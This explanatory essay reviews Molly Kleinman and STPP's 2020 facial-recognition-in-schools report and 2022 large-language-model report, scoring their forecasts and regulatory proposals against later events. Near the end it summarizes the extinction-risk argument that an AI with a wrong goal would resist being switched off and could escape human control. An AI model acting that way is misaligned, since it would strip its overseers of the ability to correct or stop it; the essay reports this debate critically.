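# Molly Kleinman on generative AI policy and technology assessment

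## Kleinman, STPP and the 2020 report on facial recognition in schools

Molly Kleinman is managing director of the Science, Technology, and Public Policy program (STPP), a research, teaching and policy center in the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy. She works on technology assessment, which means studying a technology's likely social effects early enough to influence its design, use or regulation. She co-wrote a 2020 STPP report on facial recognition in schools and an April 2022 STPP report on large language models (LLMs), the AI models trained on very large amounts of text and now used in chatbots such as ChatGPT.

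The 2022 report is worth reading now mainly because it came out seven months before ChatGPT. Its forecasts and policy proposals were written before most people had used the technology, so readers can compare them with what happened. Kleinman has since advised governments in Michigan on generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, code or other content. She is the third of four authors on the first report and the sixth of seven on the second, so not every line in them is necessarily her personal opinion.

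### From copyright to technology policy

Kleinman worked in libraries before she worked on AI. In early 2009 she was the University of Michigan Library's copyright specialist. In an interview for Creative Commons' *University of Michigan Library* (2009), she described her job as giving workshops and one-to-one advice to people who wanted to use copyrighted work or protect their own. She was not a lawyer, but she thought a librarian could explain the law in plainer language.

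Kleinman was an enthusiast for Creative Commons, a nonprofit whose free licenses let authors permit reuse of their work in advance. She introduced the licenses to academic librarians in a November 2008 article, which Open Access News excerpted in *CC in academic settings* (2008). A year later, when she was special assistant to the dean of libraries, she wrote a fundraising letter for the organization. In that letter, *Commoner Letter #4*, Kleinman (2009) called the copyright system "madly out-of-whack" and accused "Big Content" of spreading propaganda about what the law forbids. She sympathized with users and urged librarians to rely more boldly on fair use, an exception in US copyright law that later became a central defense for companies that train language models on copyrighted text.

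She later earned a doctorate in higher education policy at Michigan, with a graduate certificate from STPP. She also managed a science education program at the university's medical school, and by 2020 she was STPP's program manager. According to her current STPP biography, *Molly Kleinman*, she is an elected trustee of the Ann Arbor District Library and once chaired the city's transportation commission. Her professional background is in how institutions, especially universities, adopt technologies and handle information, rather than in computer science.

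### The analogical case study

Both reports came from STPP's Technology Assessment Project, which public policy professor Shobita Parthasarathy directs. The project anticipates what a new technology will do by studying what older ones did. It called this method analogical case comparison in the 2020 report and renamed it the analogical case study in the 2022 report.

The premise comes from science and technology studies, an academic field concerned with the history, politics and social side of technology. Scholars in the field argue that societies develop, adopt and fight over technologies in recurring patterns. *What's in the Chatterbox?* (Okerlund, Klasky and colleagues, 2022) hypothesizes that people who understand how societies managed past technologies can anticipate how they might manage a new one. Old controversies also show who tends to object, which groups a technology may affect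 and what remedies might be feasible.

Work on the language model project began in May 2021 with training. The team of faculty, staff, a postdoctoral fellow and students started with basic history and sociology of technology. They then read the little that scholars and journalists had written about language models by then, along with some speculative fiction by N. K. Jemisin to stimulate their creativity.

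Then they brainstormed two types of older cases. A Type 1 case resembles the new technology in function. For a language model, that means something that processes large amounts of data, often to make predictions. A Type 2 case resembles it in expected consequences, such as racial bias or heavy energy use, even if the device is very different, so the study of AI included medical instruments. Team members researched the cases, presented them to one another, discussed what they implied for language models and listed more cases. They repeated the cycle until they were confident they had exhausted the implications they could anticipate.

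The 2020 project ran in much the same way. During the first round of reading, the team identified cases it had not listed at the start, including the breathalyzer.

### "Cameras in the Classroom"

Facial recognition software measures a face in an image, turns the measurements into a string of numbers and looks for a match in a database. A phone that unlocks for its owner makes one comparison, while a school system that scans everyone who walks past a camera may compare each face with a whole list. In *Cameras in the Classroom*, Galligan, Rosenfeld and colleagues chose schools because few had yet bought the technology and children are a vulnerable population. They worked from eleven older cases. Some are technologies in the ordinary sense, such as fingerprinting, metal detectors and Aadhaar, India's national biometric identity system. Others are practices or institutions, such as police officers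 stationed in schools, the police tactic of stop and frisk, and a 1990 court ruling about who owns a patient's cells. The authors justify this range by defining technology to include its human and physical parts.

The 2020 report draws on the history of closed-circuit television (CCTV) in British schools to forecast the effects of facial recognition. About 85 percent of UK secondary schools had cameras, and the stated purpose was safety. Since nobody watched the feeds constantly, the cameras did little to prevent crime and often just moved it out of view. But staff found other uses for them, such as catching truants, smokers and bullies. Students told interviewers that camera operators judged pupils by their clothes, and that a hoodie was enough to attract suspicion. Many resented the cameras and felt powerless to do anything about them.

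A school facial recognition system is also a network of cameras that administrators buy for security, so Galligan and colleagues expect the same "mission creep", the gradual spread of a tool to unannounced uses. They also expect worse effects, because the software can identify each student and log when they arrive, where they go, and even what they borrow or eat.

The British history is real but narrow evidence, because most of the material on school cameras comes from one scholar, Taylor, with more interviews by Birnhack and colleagues. Interviews are good evidence that students felt watched but weaker evidence of how often staff misused the footage, and they cannot show that students would feel worse under a system that recognized them by name.

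The authors forecast five harms and use CCTV to support three of the forecasts: schools would make constant surveillance seem normal, narrow the definition of an "acceptable" student, and entrench inaccuracy, since even trained observers make many mistakes with poor footage. The other two harms are more racism and a market in student data.

Schools' use of metal detectors is one of the better-documented cases of racism. Among public schools that searched students daily with detectors, 91 percent were high-violence schools with mostly minority enrollment. Researchers found no conclusive evidence that detectors made schools safer, and students in schools with them felt less safe, even after the researchers controlled for the level of violence.

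Galligan and colleagues use Vigilant Solutions to illustrate the data market. It gave away license-plate cameras because the data they gathered was worth more than the hardware, and it later moved into schools. They also use the breathalyzer as an example of inaccuracy. Over twelve months, judges in two states barred evidence from more than 30,000 breath tests after police departments had failed to maintain or calibrate the machines. They doubt that an underfunded school would maintain its equipment any better.

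Their main recommendation is a ban on facial recognition in schools. Behind it stand fifteen fallback recommendations for places that go ahead anyway, and these are hardly permissive:

- Four are for national governments. The first is a moratorium on all use in schools, which the authors expected to last five years, while an advisory committee designed a regulatory system. The others are that committee, privacy and data security laws, and technical oversight.
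- Two are for states: an expert committee, with no adoption until it has given guidance, and technology offices to help schools.
- Nine are for schools and districts. Among other things, they should not buy the technology if any alternative would do, should delete student data at least once a year, should never use the system to police behavior, and should employ at least one person in each school to run it.

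A district that followed the last of these would have to pay a permanent salary for every building. The fallback list alone would stop many purchases.

### How much depends on accuracy

Galligan and colleagues write that establishing and maintaining accuracy in facial recognition is "exceedingly difficult and sometimes impossible". They are writing about systems in daily use by schools, where cameras are old, children's faces change and a staff member makes the final decision on each match.

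The report's main test data come from a December 2019 study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST examined 189 algorithms from 99 developers and found that error rates varied with race, sex and age. Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be falsely matched. Women were two to five times more likely than men to be falsely matched, depending on the software. The algorithms also did poorly on children.

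Those ratios are hard to interpret without the underlying error rates, because an error that is a hundred times more common than a very rare one may still be rare. The authors also cite a 2018 study by Buolamwini and Gebru for the claim that error rates for white men are below one percent, but that study measured how well software classifies a person's gender, which is a different task from identifying the person. The NIST results are seven years old, so they don't show how well a product on sale in 2026 performs. A school considering such a product would need NIST's newer results for its algorithm, broken down by group and preferably including children.

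Better algorithms would weaken part of the argument but not refute it. Suppose a school checks 1,000 people a day against a watchlist, and the software wrongly flags one person in 1,000. Staff would face about one false alarm every school day, or some 180 a year, in a school that will most likely never have a shooting. Software with a tenth of the error rate would still produce about 18 a year. If the errors cluster in certain groups, the same children will keep getting stopped. Because attacks are so rare, it is also hard to show that the system has prevented one, a problem the authors do raise.

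Galligan and colleagues' case for a ban does not depend on error rates. They argue that perfect accuracy could make the technology more damaging, because a system that never loses track of a student would be better at surveillance. No improvement in test results would therefore change their conclusion, but a reader who cares mostly about mistaken identity has less reason to support a ban.

### New York after Lockport

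The best-known American case was already under way when the report appeared. Lockport, a school district in western New York, had installed a security system that used 300 cameras to scan faces (Foss, 2023, *Amid moratorium, state issues report on use of biometrics in school settings*). The state education department approved the system in November 2019, and the district switched it on in January 2020. That June, the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) sued the department, arguing that the approval broke student privacy law (ACLU, *New York Creates First-in-the-Nation Moratorium on Facial Recognition in Schools*).

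State legislators then passed a moratorium on biometric technology in schools in July 2020. Galligan and colleagues mention the bill as awaiting the governor's signature, so their report cannot have caused its passage. The law took effect on December 22, 2020, according to Moreira and Fallon's *Update on the Commissioner of Education’s Determination* (2023). It barred schools from buying or using almost any biometric technology until at least July 2022. It also ordered a state report on twelve topics, including false matches by race, sex and age, the cost of maintenance and whether the technology protects anyone (New York State Senate, *Use of biometric identifying technology in schools*). The NYCLU accused state officials, some of them in the education department, of approving grants for such systems during the moratorium.

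The state report came out in August 2023. According to Time, the report noted that 70 percent of school shooters between 1980 and 2019 were current students, whom a camera would recognize as belonging there. In September the education commissioner, Betty Rosa, prohibited facial recognition in all New York schools until further order. Her order (New York State Education Department, 2023) cited the risk of more false matches for people of color, women, children and other groups, the possibility that schools would act without parents' consent, and the lack of real cases in which the technology had helped prevent violence.

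The same order let schools decide for themselves about other biometric tools. That is why the Security Industry Association, a trade group, could announce it as good news in *New York Lifts Ban on Biometric Technologies in K-12 Schools* (2023).

The evidence that the STPP report influenced the ban comes from STPP's *Facial Recognition in Schools*, a project page without a named author. According to that page, the state technology office cited the 2020 report for its finding that facial recognition would normalize surveillance, as CCTV had in Britain. The page also attributes the ban to the state legislature, but the commissioner imposed it.

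Rosa's order does not mention STPP, and it conflicts with the 2020 report on one point. Galligan and colleagues treat fingerprinting in schools as a warning because it taught children to hand over their biometric data without a thought, but Rosa listed fingerprint identification among the tools whose concerns were "minimal/beneficial". New York reached STPP's conclusion about facial recognition mostly because of error, consent and a lack of benefits, and did not accept the wider argument about habituation. The citation in the background study makes it plausible that STPP had some influence, though probably a modest one.

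### What the method can and cannot support

The choice of cases is open to an obvious criticism: all eleven involve controversy or harm, so the team was bound to find patterns of failure. Galligan and colleagues describe people unlocking their phones with their faces and mention that fingerprint payment can spare poorer children the stigma of a free lunch, but none of their full case studies is about a biometric technology that people came to accept without much damage.

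Type 2 cases add some circularity because the researchers select them for sharing consequences that people already expect from the new technology. Stop and frisk can show in detail how a supposedly neutral security practice becomes discriminatory, but it is not independent evidence that facial recognition will do the same, since the researchers chose it because facial recognition was already suspected of bias.

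The method has no rule for weighing the differences between a new technology and the older one it is compared to. In the 2020 report, these differences nearly always support the conclusion that facial recognition will do more harm than CCTV because it is similar but more powerful. One could argue instead that software that alerts staff only when it detects a face on a short watchlist might give them less reason to scan footage for people in hoodies. That would depend on how a school sets it up, and the British history of CCTV does not settle the question.

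The report also gives no probabilities or dates for its forecasts. It uses "likely", "poised to" and "will" almost interchangeably, which makes it hard to say afterwards that a forecast was wrong. Deciding when to stop is also a judgment, and a team that had read different things might run out of ideas sooner or somewhere else.

Galligan and colleagues argue that "innovations are more predictable than we think", so developers and policymakers can anticipate many of the problems early and address them through design or public policy. They are responding to policymakers who often say that they cannot regulate innovation because it moves too fast and nobody can foresee its effects. They present their method as one of several, alongside scenario planning, ethics work inside laboratories and public deliberation. They also think it widens a debate that had focused on accuracy, privacy and data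 misuse, and they have a point, because a test of matching software would not have revealed the problem of the hoodie.

The method is more convincing for finding risks than for estimating them, but some of its advice needs no estimate. Before buying cameras, a school that has read about British CCTV can write a rule against using them to police behavior. It needs to know only that other schools bought cameras for one purpose and used them for another, not how likely this mission creep is.

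## The 2022 report on large language models and how its forecasts fared

STPP published *What's in the Chatterbox?* on April 27, 2022. Kleinman is one of its seven authors, but two others spoke for it in public. The quotations in the University of Michigan's press release, *New language-learning algorithms risk reinforcing inequalities, social fragmentation, per U-M study* (2022), came from Parthasarathy and Johanna Okerlund, then a postdoctoral fellow at STPP. Parthasarathy was also the expert featured in Scientific American's *How Language-Generation AIs Could Transform Science*.

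GPT-3, released in 2020 by OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, was the model everyone measured others against at the time. It had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned about language, and was trained on 570 gigabytes of text. When OpenAI asked people whether a news article came from GPT-3 or from a person, they answered correctly 52 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Okerlund and colleagues thought that most people knew nothing about LLMs, except for readers of technology news who had followed a dispute at Google. The company had fired the researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell after they co-wrote a paper critical of LLMs.

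### Six forecasts from older technologies

The team studied dozens of older cases and arrived at six forecasts. Three are about what it takes to build LLMs and get people to accept them.

The first is environmental injustice. LLMs need data centers, and the team expected companies to look for cheap land and push out poor and minority residents. American highway planners did the same in the early 1960s, when they displaced about 32,400 families a year. The team expected governments to then label the data centers "critical infrastructure", as they had done with oil pipelines, and treat protesters as criminals.

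The team also expected demand for data to grow. It drew an analogy to genetics, where one person's decision exposes others. Police identified the Golden State Killer through the DNA of distant relatives who had never agreed to help find him. Similarly, a model trained on one person's posts might reveal things about a whole family. The team expected people to become warier of sharing personal information online, and developers to seek out texts from marginalized communities to make their corpora more diverse.

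The third forecast is rapid normalization. Many farmers hated the first cars, but some found that the engine could shell corn or help shear sheep, and manufacturers then advertised the car as a flexible source of power. Okerlund and colleagues likewise expected LLM developers to promote their product as adaptable and empowering, and to get trusted institutions to adopt it early. They also expected developers to blame other people for the product's errors, as Boeing blamed the pilots after a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in 2018. Boeing had installed new flight-control software without alerting regulators. Governments grounded the plane only after a second crash, in Ethiopia, brought the death toll to 346.

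The remaining forecasts are about the use of LLMs. The team expected LLMs to reinforce inequality, reasoning largely by analogy with medical devices. It also expected them to remake labor and expertise. Genetic counselors, for example, still have work now that people can order cheap DNA tests online, but they mostly see the complicated and stressful cases. Finally, the team expected LLMs to increase social fragmentation, partly because each user could get information tailored to their own views and partly because nobody would be sure who had written anything. It compared the uncertainty about authorship to the case of Turnitin, a program that checks student essays for plagiarism, and the industry that grew up to help students get past it.

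### The spirometer

A spirometer measures how much air a person can breathe in and out. Doctors use it to diagnose conditions such as asthma and emphysema. The patient breathes into a tube, and software compares the result with a "normal" value that depends partly on the patient's race.

Okerlund and colleagues trace this correction to slavery. White slaveholders used early spirometers to argue that Black people were physically inferior. Enslaved people did have lower readings than free white people, but the slaveholders ignored the effects of forced labor and abuse. The supposed racial difference later went into printed tables of normal values and then into the software. Most people who operate the machines today don't know it is there.

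Suppose the software expects 4.0 liters from a white man and, because of the correction, 15 percent less, or 3.4 liters, from a Black man of the same age and height. If both men breathe out 3.2 liters, the white man has reached 80 percent of his expected value and the Black man 94 percent. A clinic that investigates everyone below 85 percent would give only the white man more tests, even though the two readings were identical. Such a correction can also cost people money. In 1999, when employees of an insulation manufacturer sought disability payments for lung disease caused by asbestos, the company required Black workers to show worse lung function than white workers.

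The team then imagines an LLM app that summarizes medical papers and recommends care. Some papers in its corpus include the race correction without question, and others have no data on certain groups. The model learns those patterns and repeats them in its advice. The doctor and patient can't see the correction factor in the app's fluent text, so they take the advice as objective, and the patient bears the consequences.

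This is a believable way for harm to happen, and the report was right that adding more data would not be enough to prevent it. But biases are harder to remove from an LLM than from a spirometer, which applies a formula that people can replace. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended race-neutral formulas, but an LLM has no single line of code to delete. Its training data probably also includes work by the scholars who exposed the spirometer's history, though, so a model may well repeat their criticism when someone asks about race and lung function. The analogy cannot show how often a model would give the biased answer. To find out, researchers would have to submit the same case many times and change only the patient's race.

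### Translation

Okerlund and colleagues' most specific technical forecast was that LLMs were unlikely to translate well, "even to and from English and Chinese", because their training corpora were mostly in English and, to a lesser extent, Chinese. They expected scientists in other countries to try LLMs for translation, find the results full of errors and stop, but still use LLMs to polish their own English.

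This forecast was too pessimistic for widely written languages. People now routinely use chatbots to translate between English and Chinese. The claim that quality drops for languages with little digital text is more plausible, but it is hard to prove wrong, because the authors name no language or error rate and some language will always be the worst served.

They also raised a concern that better average quality does not resolve. Many hearing people think a cochlear implant cures deafness, and deaf activists fear that this belief will lead to cuts in interpreters and other services. A hospital that has seen a chatbot handle Spanish well might likewise dismiss its interpreters, including those for languages the chatbot handles badly. Whether that happens depends more on hospital managers than on the models.

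### Work

Okerlund and colleagues predicted that LLMs would "transform, rather than replace, most occupations". The jobs they named included customer service, and the comparison with genetic counseling implies that chatbots would handle routine calls and leave the harder ones to staff.

Job counts alone could not confirm this, because they would not show which calls the remaining staff handle. Researchers would have to compare the calls that staff took before and after a company introduced a chatbot. The report also does not define when a shrinking occupation counts as replaced rather than transformed.

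Genetic counselors are a rather optimistic comparison for call center workers, because they have graduate training and kept the cases that needed it. The team's other example, supermarket cashiers who now help frustrated customers with self-checkout machines, seems closer.

The executive summary predicts that LLMs will completely eliminate some technology jobs, such as moderating content on social media. The full report predicts that LLMs will create a division of labor between well-paid policy staff in rich countries and poorly paid workers elsewhere who clean up the technology's failures. Either or both could happen, and the report does not estimate how many jobs will be lost or created.

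The report was more accurate about labor unrest, which it predicted would start with unions. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won limits on how studios could use it.

### Detecting AI-written text

The team's clearest success was predicting an arms race over AI-written text. Okerlund and colleagues wrote that students would use LLMs for their papers, teachers would look for ways to detect it, and companies would sell tools to both sides. Turnitin released a detector for AI writing in April 2023. OpenAI withdrew its own detector that July because it was not accurate enough, and other companies now sell software that rewords AI text to evade detectors.

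The analogy worked unusually well because so little had changed. The schools, the students' reasons to cheat, and even one of the companies were the same. But the analogy missed a difference that matters to anyone falsely accused. Plagiarism software shows the passage a student supposedly copied, so the student and teacher can compare the two, while a detector of AI writing gives only a score, with no original to look at. If a detector wrongly flags one honest essay in a hundred, a university that runs 20,000 honest essays through it will get 200 false alarms, and those students will have trouble clearing their names.

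*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) offers some evidence on whether people or programs are better at spotting machine-written prose. The researchers gave a model extra training on historical texts and had it imitate the style of the period. The imitations passed an automated evaluation, but human evaluators could still tell them from real historical writing. The task was too narrow to show that a teacher would recognize an ordinary AI-written essay, but the result suggests that schools should not assume a program would be better at it.

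The authors expected "cultures of suspicion on a massive scale" in the long run, but they proposed no way to measure suspicion.

### Publishers and peer review

The report examines one profession in detail, scientific research. Its main economic forecast is that academic publishers would use their private collections of articles to build their own LLMs. They might bundle these with journal subscriptions, which would make it harder for universities tired of high prices to cancel. Okerlund and colleagues thought it less likely that publishers would sell their texts to the large AI companies, because that would in effect make the texts available to everyone.

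In January 2024 Elsevier launched Scopus AI, which answers questions using article abstracts from its Scopus database. Elsevier built it on an existing general-purpose model, so the team was right about the strategy but wrong that a publisher would need to train its own LLM. The "less likely" forecast failed within about two years, as Wiley and Informa, the owner of Taylor & Francis, disclosed in 2024 that they had licensed content to AI developers.

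The team's best analogy is Myriad Genetics, a company that once had a near-monopoly on US testing for the BRCA genes, which are linked to breast and ovarian cancer. Myriad lost the monopoly in 2013 but kept its private database of mutations. Scientists who tried to build a public alternative had to rely on volunteers to send in results and could not match Myriad's database. Publishers also own data that others would struggle to assemble, but they lose some of that advantage with every license they sell to an AI company, a trade-off the report does not discuss.

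The forecast about peer review is harder to judge. Journals ask experts to assess manuscripts before publication, and editors have trouble finding enough willing experts. Okerlund and colleagues expected editors to turn to LLMs and get rigid, conservative reviews. They reasoned that a model trained on old papers will favor work that resembles them, and so will probably fail to recognize anything truly new. They also expected scientists to rebel, as patent agents and lawyers had after Congress required the US Patent Office to hire technically trained examiners in 1836. Those examiners found that very few applications deserved a patent, and the agents and lawyers protested until officials got the examiners to lower their standards.

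The forecast combines two failures. A conservative reviewer rejects good new work, while a lenient reviewer who praises everything also misses what is new but does much less harm to the author of an original paper. A proper test would give models and human experts the same set of old manuscripts, exclude later knowledge from the models' training data, and compare how well each group identified the papers that turned out to matter. Human experts are essential to the test because the authors concede that people are bad at this too.

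### "Replicate the past"

The peer review forecast is based on a general view of LLMs. In a code of conduct for developers, Okerlund and colleagues write that LLMs "are conservative" and "replicate the past". They add that any knowledge of the world these models have is "coincidental", because developers trained them to model language.

On December 2, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a proof that settles the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades. The problem can be stated for ℓ², the space of infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. A bounded linear operator T turns each list into another, respects addition and scaling, and never stretches a list by more than some fixed factor. A closed subspace M is invariant if T never moves anything out of it (T(M) ⊆ M). The whole space and the subspace that contains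 only the zero list are always invariant. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on ℓ² must have another closed invariant subspace.

In a complex space of finite dimension at least two, the answer is yes. T always has an eigenvector, a nonzero vector that it only rescales, and the line through that vector is invariant. In ℓ² the answer is no, because Claude constructed an operator with no invariant subspace except those two.

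Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an outside check of the result. The auditors rebuilt Anthropic's formal version of the proof, which is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step, and it passed three separate proof checkers. They also confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces, the family that includes ℓ². Mathematicians already had counterexamples for the broader family of Banach spaces. Anthropic credits the result to an internal Claude model. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the proof and improved its presentation.

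Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) describes another success, progress on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 percent of these zeros satisfy the hypothesis, and an unreleased version of Claude raised the figure to 67.2 percent.

The claim that LLMs "replicate the past" is no longer true in general. Claude could not have copied the counterexample from its corpus, because nobody had found one before. "Coincidental" was a poor word even in 2022. A model predicts the next line of a chemistry textbook better if it has learned some chemistry, so its knowledge is a by-product of training rather than an accident.

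The team still had a point when it warned that LLMs could preserve "historically suspended" pictures of cultures that are still changing. Developers can check a mathematical answer and reward a model for getting it right, even if it resembles nothing in the corpus, but they have no such check for whether a description of a living community is out of date. The mathematical results do not address this concern, but they do weaken the argument about peer review, since a model trained on old papers is evidently not confined to what those papers contain. Recognizing someone else's new result is still a different skill from producing one.

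Models are not very good at imitating the prose of the past when asked. Underwood and colleagues also gave a current model examples of period prose, without extra training, and it failed to match the style. If models do reflect a past period, it is probably a recent one.

### Forecasts that are hard to test

Large language models quickly became normal, but not quite in the way Okerlund and colleagues expected. The team had described a chain in which large companies build the models, other firms turn them into apps, and the public uses the apps. ChatGPT came straight from its developer, and people tried it before most institutions had decided what to do about it.

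The forecast that people would share less about themselves online was testable, which is to its credit, but it was probably wrong. ChatGPT became popular even though users have to type their questions about health, work or family into a company's system. The report partly anticipated this, noting that a deaf person or an immigrant might prefer a machine to a human interpreter because it feels more private.

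The forecasts about inequality and fragmentation are much harder to score. Okerlund and colleagues predict that LLMs will help outsider groups take part in technical debates, and also that LLMs will be less useful to marginalized groups and leave them more alienated. Both can be true of different people, but the authors do not say which effect will be larger. They also expect LLMs to impose dominant ways of speaking on everyone while giving each user a separate version of reality. If millions of people ask a few chatbots the same question, the answers could be more alike than the evening's coverage on rival cable channels, which was the team's example of fragmentation. This forecast cannot be tested because the authors do not say whether they expect answers to become more or less alike.

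## The 2022 proposals for regulation and the debate over existential risk

Galligan and colleagues had wanted to ban facial recognition in schools, but Okerlund and colleagues did not want to ban LLMs. They thought the technology could do a lot of good, though not while a handful of large companies set the priorities. In twelve recommendations, they proposed regulating those companies strictly and paying for alternatives to their models.

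### Federal approval and yearly evaluations

The first and most ambitious recommendation is that the US government, perhaps through the Federal Trade Commission, define what counts as an LLM and then evaluate and approve each one. Regulators would look at how the developer assembled and maintains the corpus, how diverse it is, how well the model performs (especially in its output about marginalized communities), how transparent the corpus and algorithms are, and how secure the data is. Developers would have to open the corpus to regulators for periodic tests, label all of the model's output, and explain in writing how they had dealt with every user complaint. The complaints would be public.

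The report sets no threshold for meeting any of these proposals. For example, a regulator could not tell from it whether a corpus that was 80 percent English was diverse enough. A developer with a hundred million users might also be tempted to use the chatbot itself to answer their complaints.

The second recommendation is easier to apply. Regulators would judge apps by their use, so they could review an LLM's summaries of patient charts and ignore its birthday poems. They would look most closely at apps that affect matters like criminal justice and patient care. They would ask whether the developer had picked a suitable model, how likely false or dangerous results were, how users would benefit, and what social or psychological harm the app might do.

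Third, a standards body such as NIST would publish yearly evaluations of LLMs, assessing much the same things as the approval process. That would give buyers better information than the developer's own advertising. A yearly schedule looks slow now, because developers often replace a model within months.

### Privacy, work and public money

Two recommendations are about personal data. Okerlund and colleagues wanted a comprehensive federal privacy and security law, which Congress had debated for years without passing. They also wanted a rule that government apps built on LLMs must never "harvest personally identifiable information." Their examples include software that assesses defendants before trial, which can hardly work without information about the defendant. The rule makes sense if "harvest" means keeping the data for other purposes, but they do not define the word.

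They also wanted every agency that regulates or uses LLMs to employ a full-time "Chief Human Rights in Tech" Officer to advise on social and equity questions. The officer would advise on purchases and watch for unequal effects once the technology was in use. It is unclear whether the officer could stop a purchase or only object to it.

The seventh recommendation is for copyright authorities to set clear rules on "LLM-generated inventions and artistic works", although inventions fall under patent law. The next three concern the environment and labor. Before anyone built a data center, officials would have to assess its effects on local utility prices, marginalized communities, the climate and human rights in the mines that supply its minerals. Governments would agree on global labor standards for technology work, including mining. The federal workplace safety agency would start to regulate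 psychological risks, because the authors expected LLMs to leave people with the harder and more distressing tasks.

The report recommends retraining, a guaranteed basic income and universal health care for workers who lose their jobs. These are very large measures given its prediction that LLMs would transform many occupations rather than replace them. They make more sense as a precaution in case that prediction was wrong.

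Finally, Okerlund and colleagues wanted the National Science Foundation to spend much more on LLMs. The money would go toward developing models that low-income and marginalized communities helped design, maintaining existing models, and researching social and environmental effects.

### The code of conduct

The recommendations were for governments. Okerlund and colleagues also wrote a voluntary code of conduct for developers. Under the code, developers would build each corpus deliberately instead of reusing whatever text was available, ask ethics experts to review it, let authors opt out, and make it public. They would also put more effort into maintaining old models, and would build and test each model for a specific purpose.

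AI companies did the opposite of the last recommendation. The most popular products are general-purpose chatbots, and their makers sell the same models to hospitals, law firms and schools. The advice is still somewhat useful to these buyers, who can test a general model on their own task before relying on it.

Opening the corpus would conflict with some of the report's other aims. The authors worried that models could assemble scattered facts about a person into a profile, and anyone could search a public corpus directly for the same facts. Limiting access to regulators and vetted researchers would avoid most of that problem, and the first recommendation would already give regulators access.

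### What became law

The European Union has adopted the largest share of STPP's 2022 proposals. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training content and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, including authors' opt-outs. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers. But developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, and requiring approval was the core of STPP's plan.

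The Act is closer to the second recommendation because it sets stricter duties for uses such as hiring, credit and policing. European legislators have postponed most of those duties until December 2027 or later.

Its labeling rules are narrower than STPP's. Developers must mark AI output so that software can detect it. People who publish deepfakes must disclose them. People who publish AI-written text to inform the public must disclose that too, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Okerlund and colleagues wanted a label on all LLM output, with information about the developer. Readers would learn very little from a label on everything, now that people use chatbots to fix a sentence or two in an email.

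In the United States, the Copyright Office has largely answered the question about artistic works. In 2023 it protected a comic book author's text and her arrangement of the pages, but not the individual pictures, which she had made with an image generator. In a 2025 report the office concluded that a person who only writes prompts does not control the result enough to be its author. How much a person must add is still decided case by case.

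Congress has considered a measure closer to open corpora. Under the CLEAR Act, which Sen. Schiff's office (2026) announced in February, developers would have to send the Register of Copyrights a summary of the copyrighted works used to train a new generative model before releasing it. A novelist could use the summary to learn whether a company had used her book, but a researcher studying how the corpus portrays deaf people would still need the texts.

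Three bills on frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, come nearest to the first recommendation, and none of them is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The differences are considerable:

- The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, 2026, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Independent organizations would do the testing.
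- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, also relies on independent organizations, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use. Developers would have to meet government safety standards and would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months.

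MONITOR has the same basic design as the approval system STPP proposed in 2022, but that does not show that STPP influenced it. Licensing was a common idea by 2023, when OpenAI was openly calling for licenses for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. MONITOR's purpose is also different, since the bills' sponsors are mainly worried about catastrophes.

### Two ideas of harm

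STPP judges AI first by how its benefits and harms fall on different groups, especially marginalized ones, while others judge it first by the chance that it causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The two sides have argued since at least March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, asked laboratories in an open letter to pause their largest experiments. In a passage that the think tank Brookings quotes, the signatories asked, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?"

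Gebru and Mitchell, whom Google had fired, replied to the letter within days with Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, two of their co-authors on the "Stochastic Parrots" paper about the dangers of LLMs. They argued that the letter's talk of powerful future minds distracted from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. They agreed with several of its recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media.

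That May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, that the history of technology suggests the greatest risks come from the people who control it.

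People who worry about extinction usually argue that companies are trying to build systems more capable than people, and that training does not reliably give a system the goals its developers intended. They argue that a system with the wrong goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not reach the goal afterwards, and that a capable enough system might succeed. The argument depends heavily on the number of people who could die. A one percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, more than almost any present harm. At one chance in a million the figure is 8,000, and nobody knows how to measure the probability.

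Sheila Jasanoff has complained about this vagueness. She is a scholar of science and technology studies, the field STPP's method comes from. In Harvard Gazette's *Is AI friend or foe?* (2024), she said that after decades of studying risk, she was struck by "how inexplicit this idea of threat is."

The equity side accepts evidence that many engineers would overlook. In *Bringing Communities In, Achieving AI for All* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), Parthasarathy and Jared Katzman, a doctoral student at Michigan, describe a Pittsburgh project in which computer scientists worked with people who lived near a polluting factory. Residents had noticed the pollution first but lacked data that officials would act on. The project combined their reports of bad smells with air measurements and video of the smokestacks. The Environmental Protection Agency agreed to review the factory's compliance,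 and within a year the owner announced that the factory would close.

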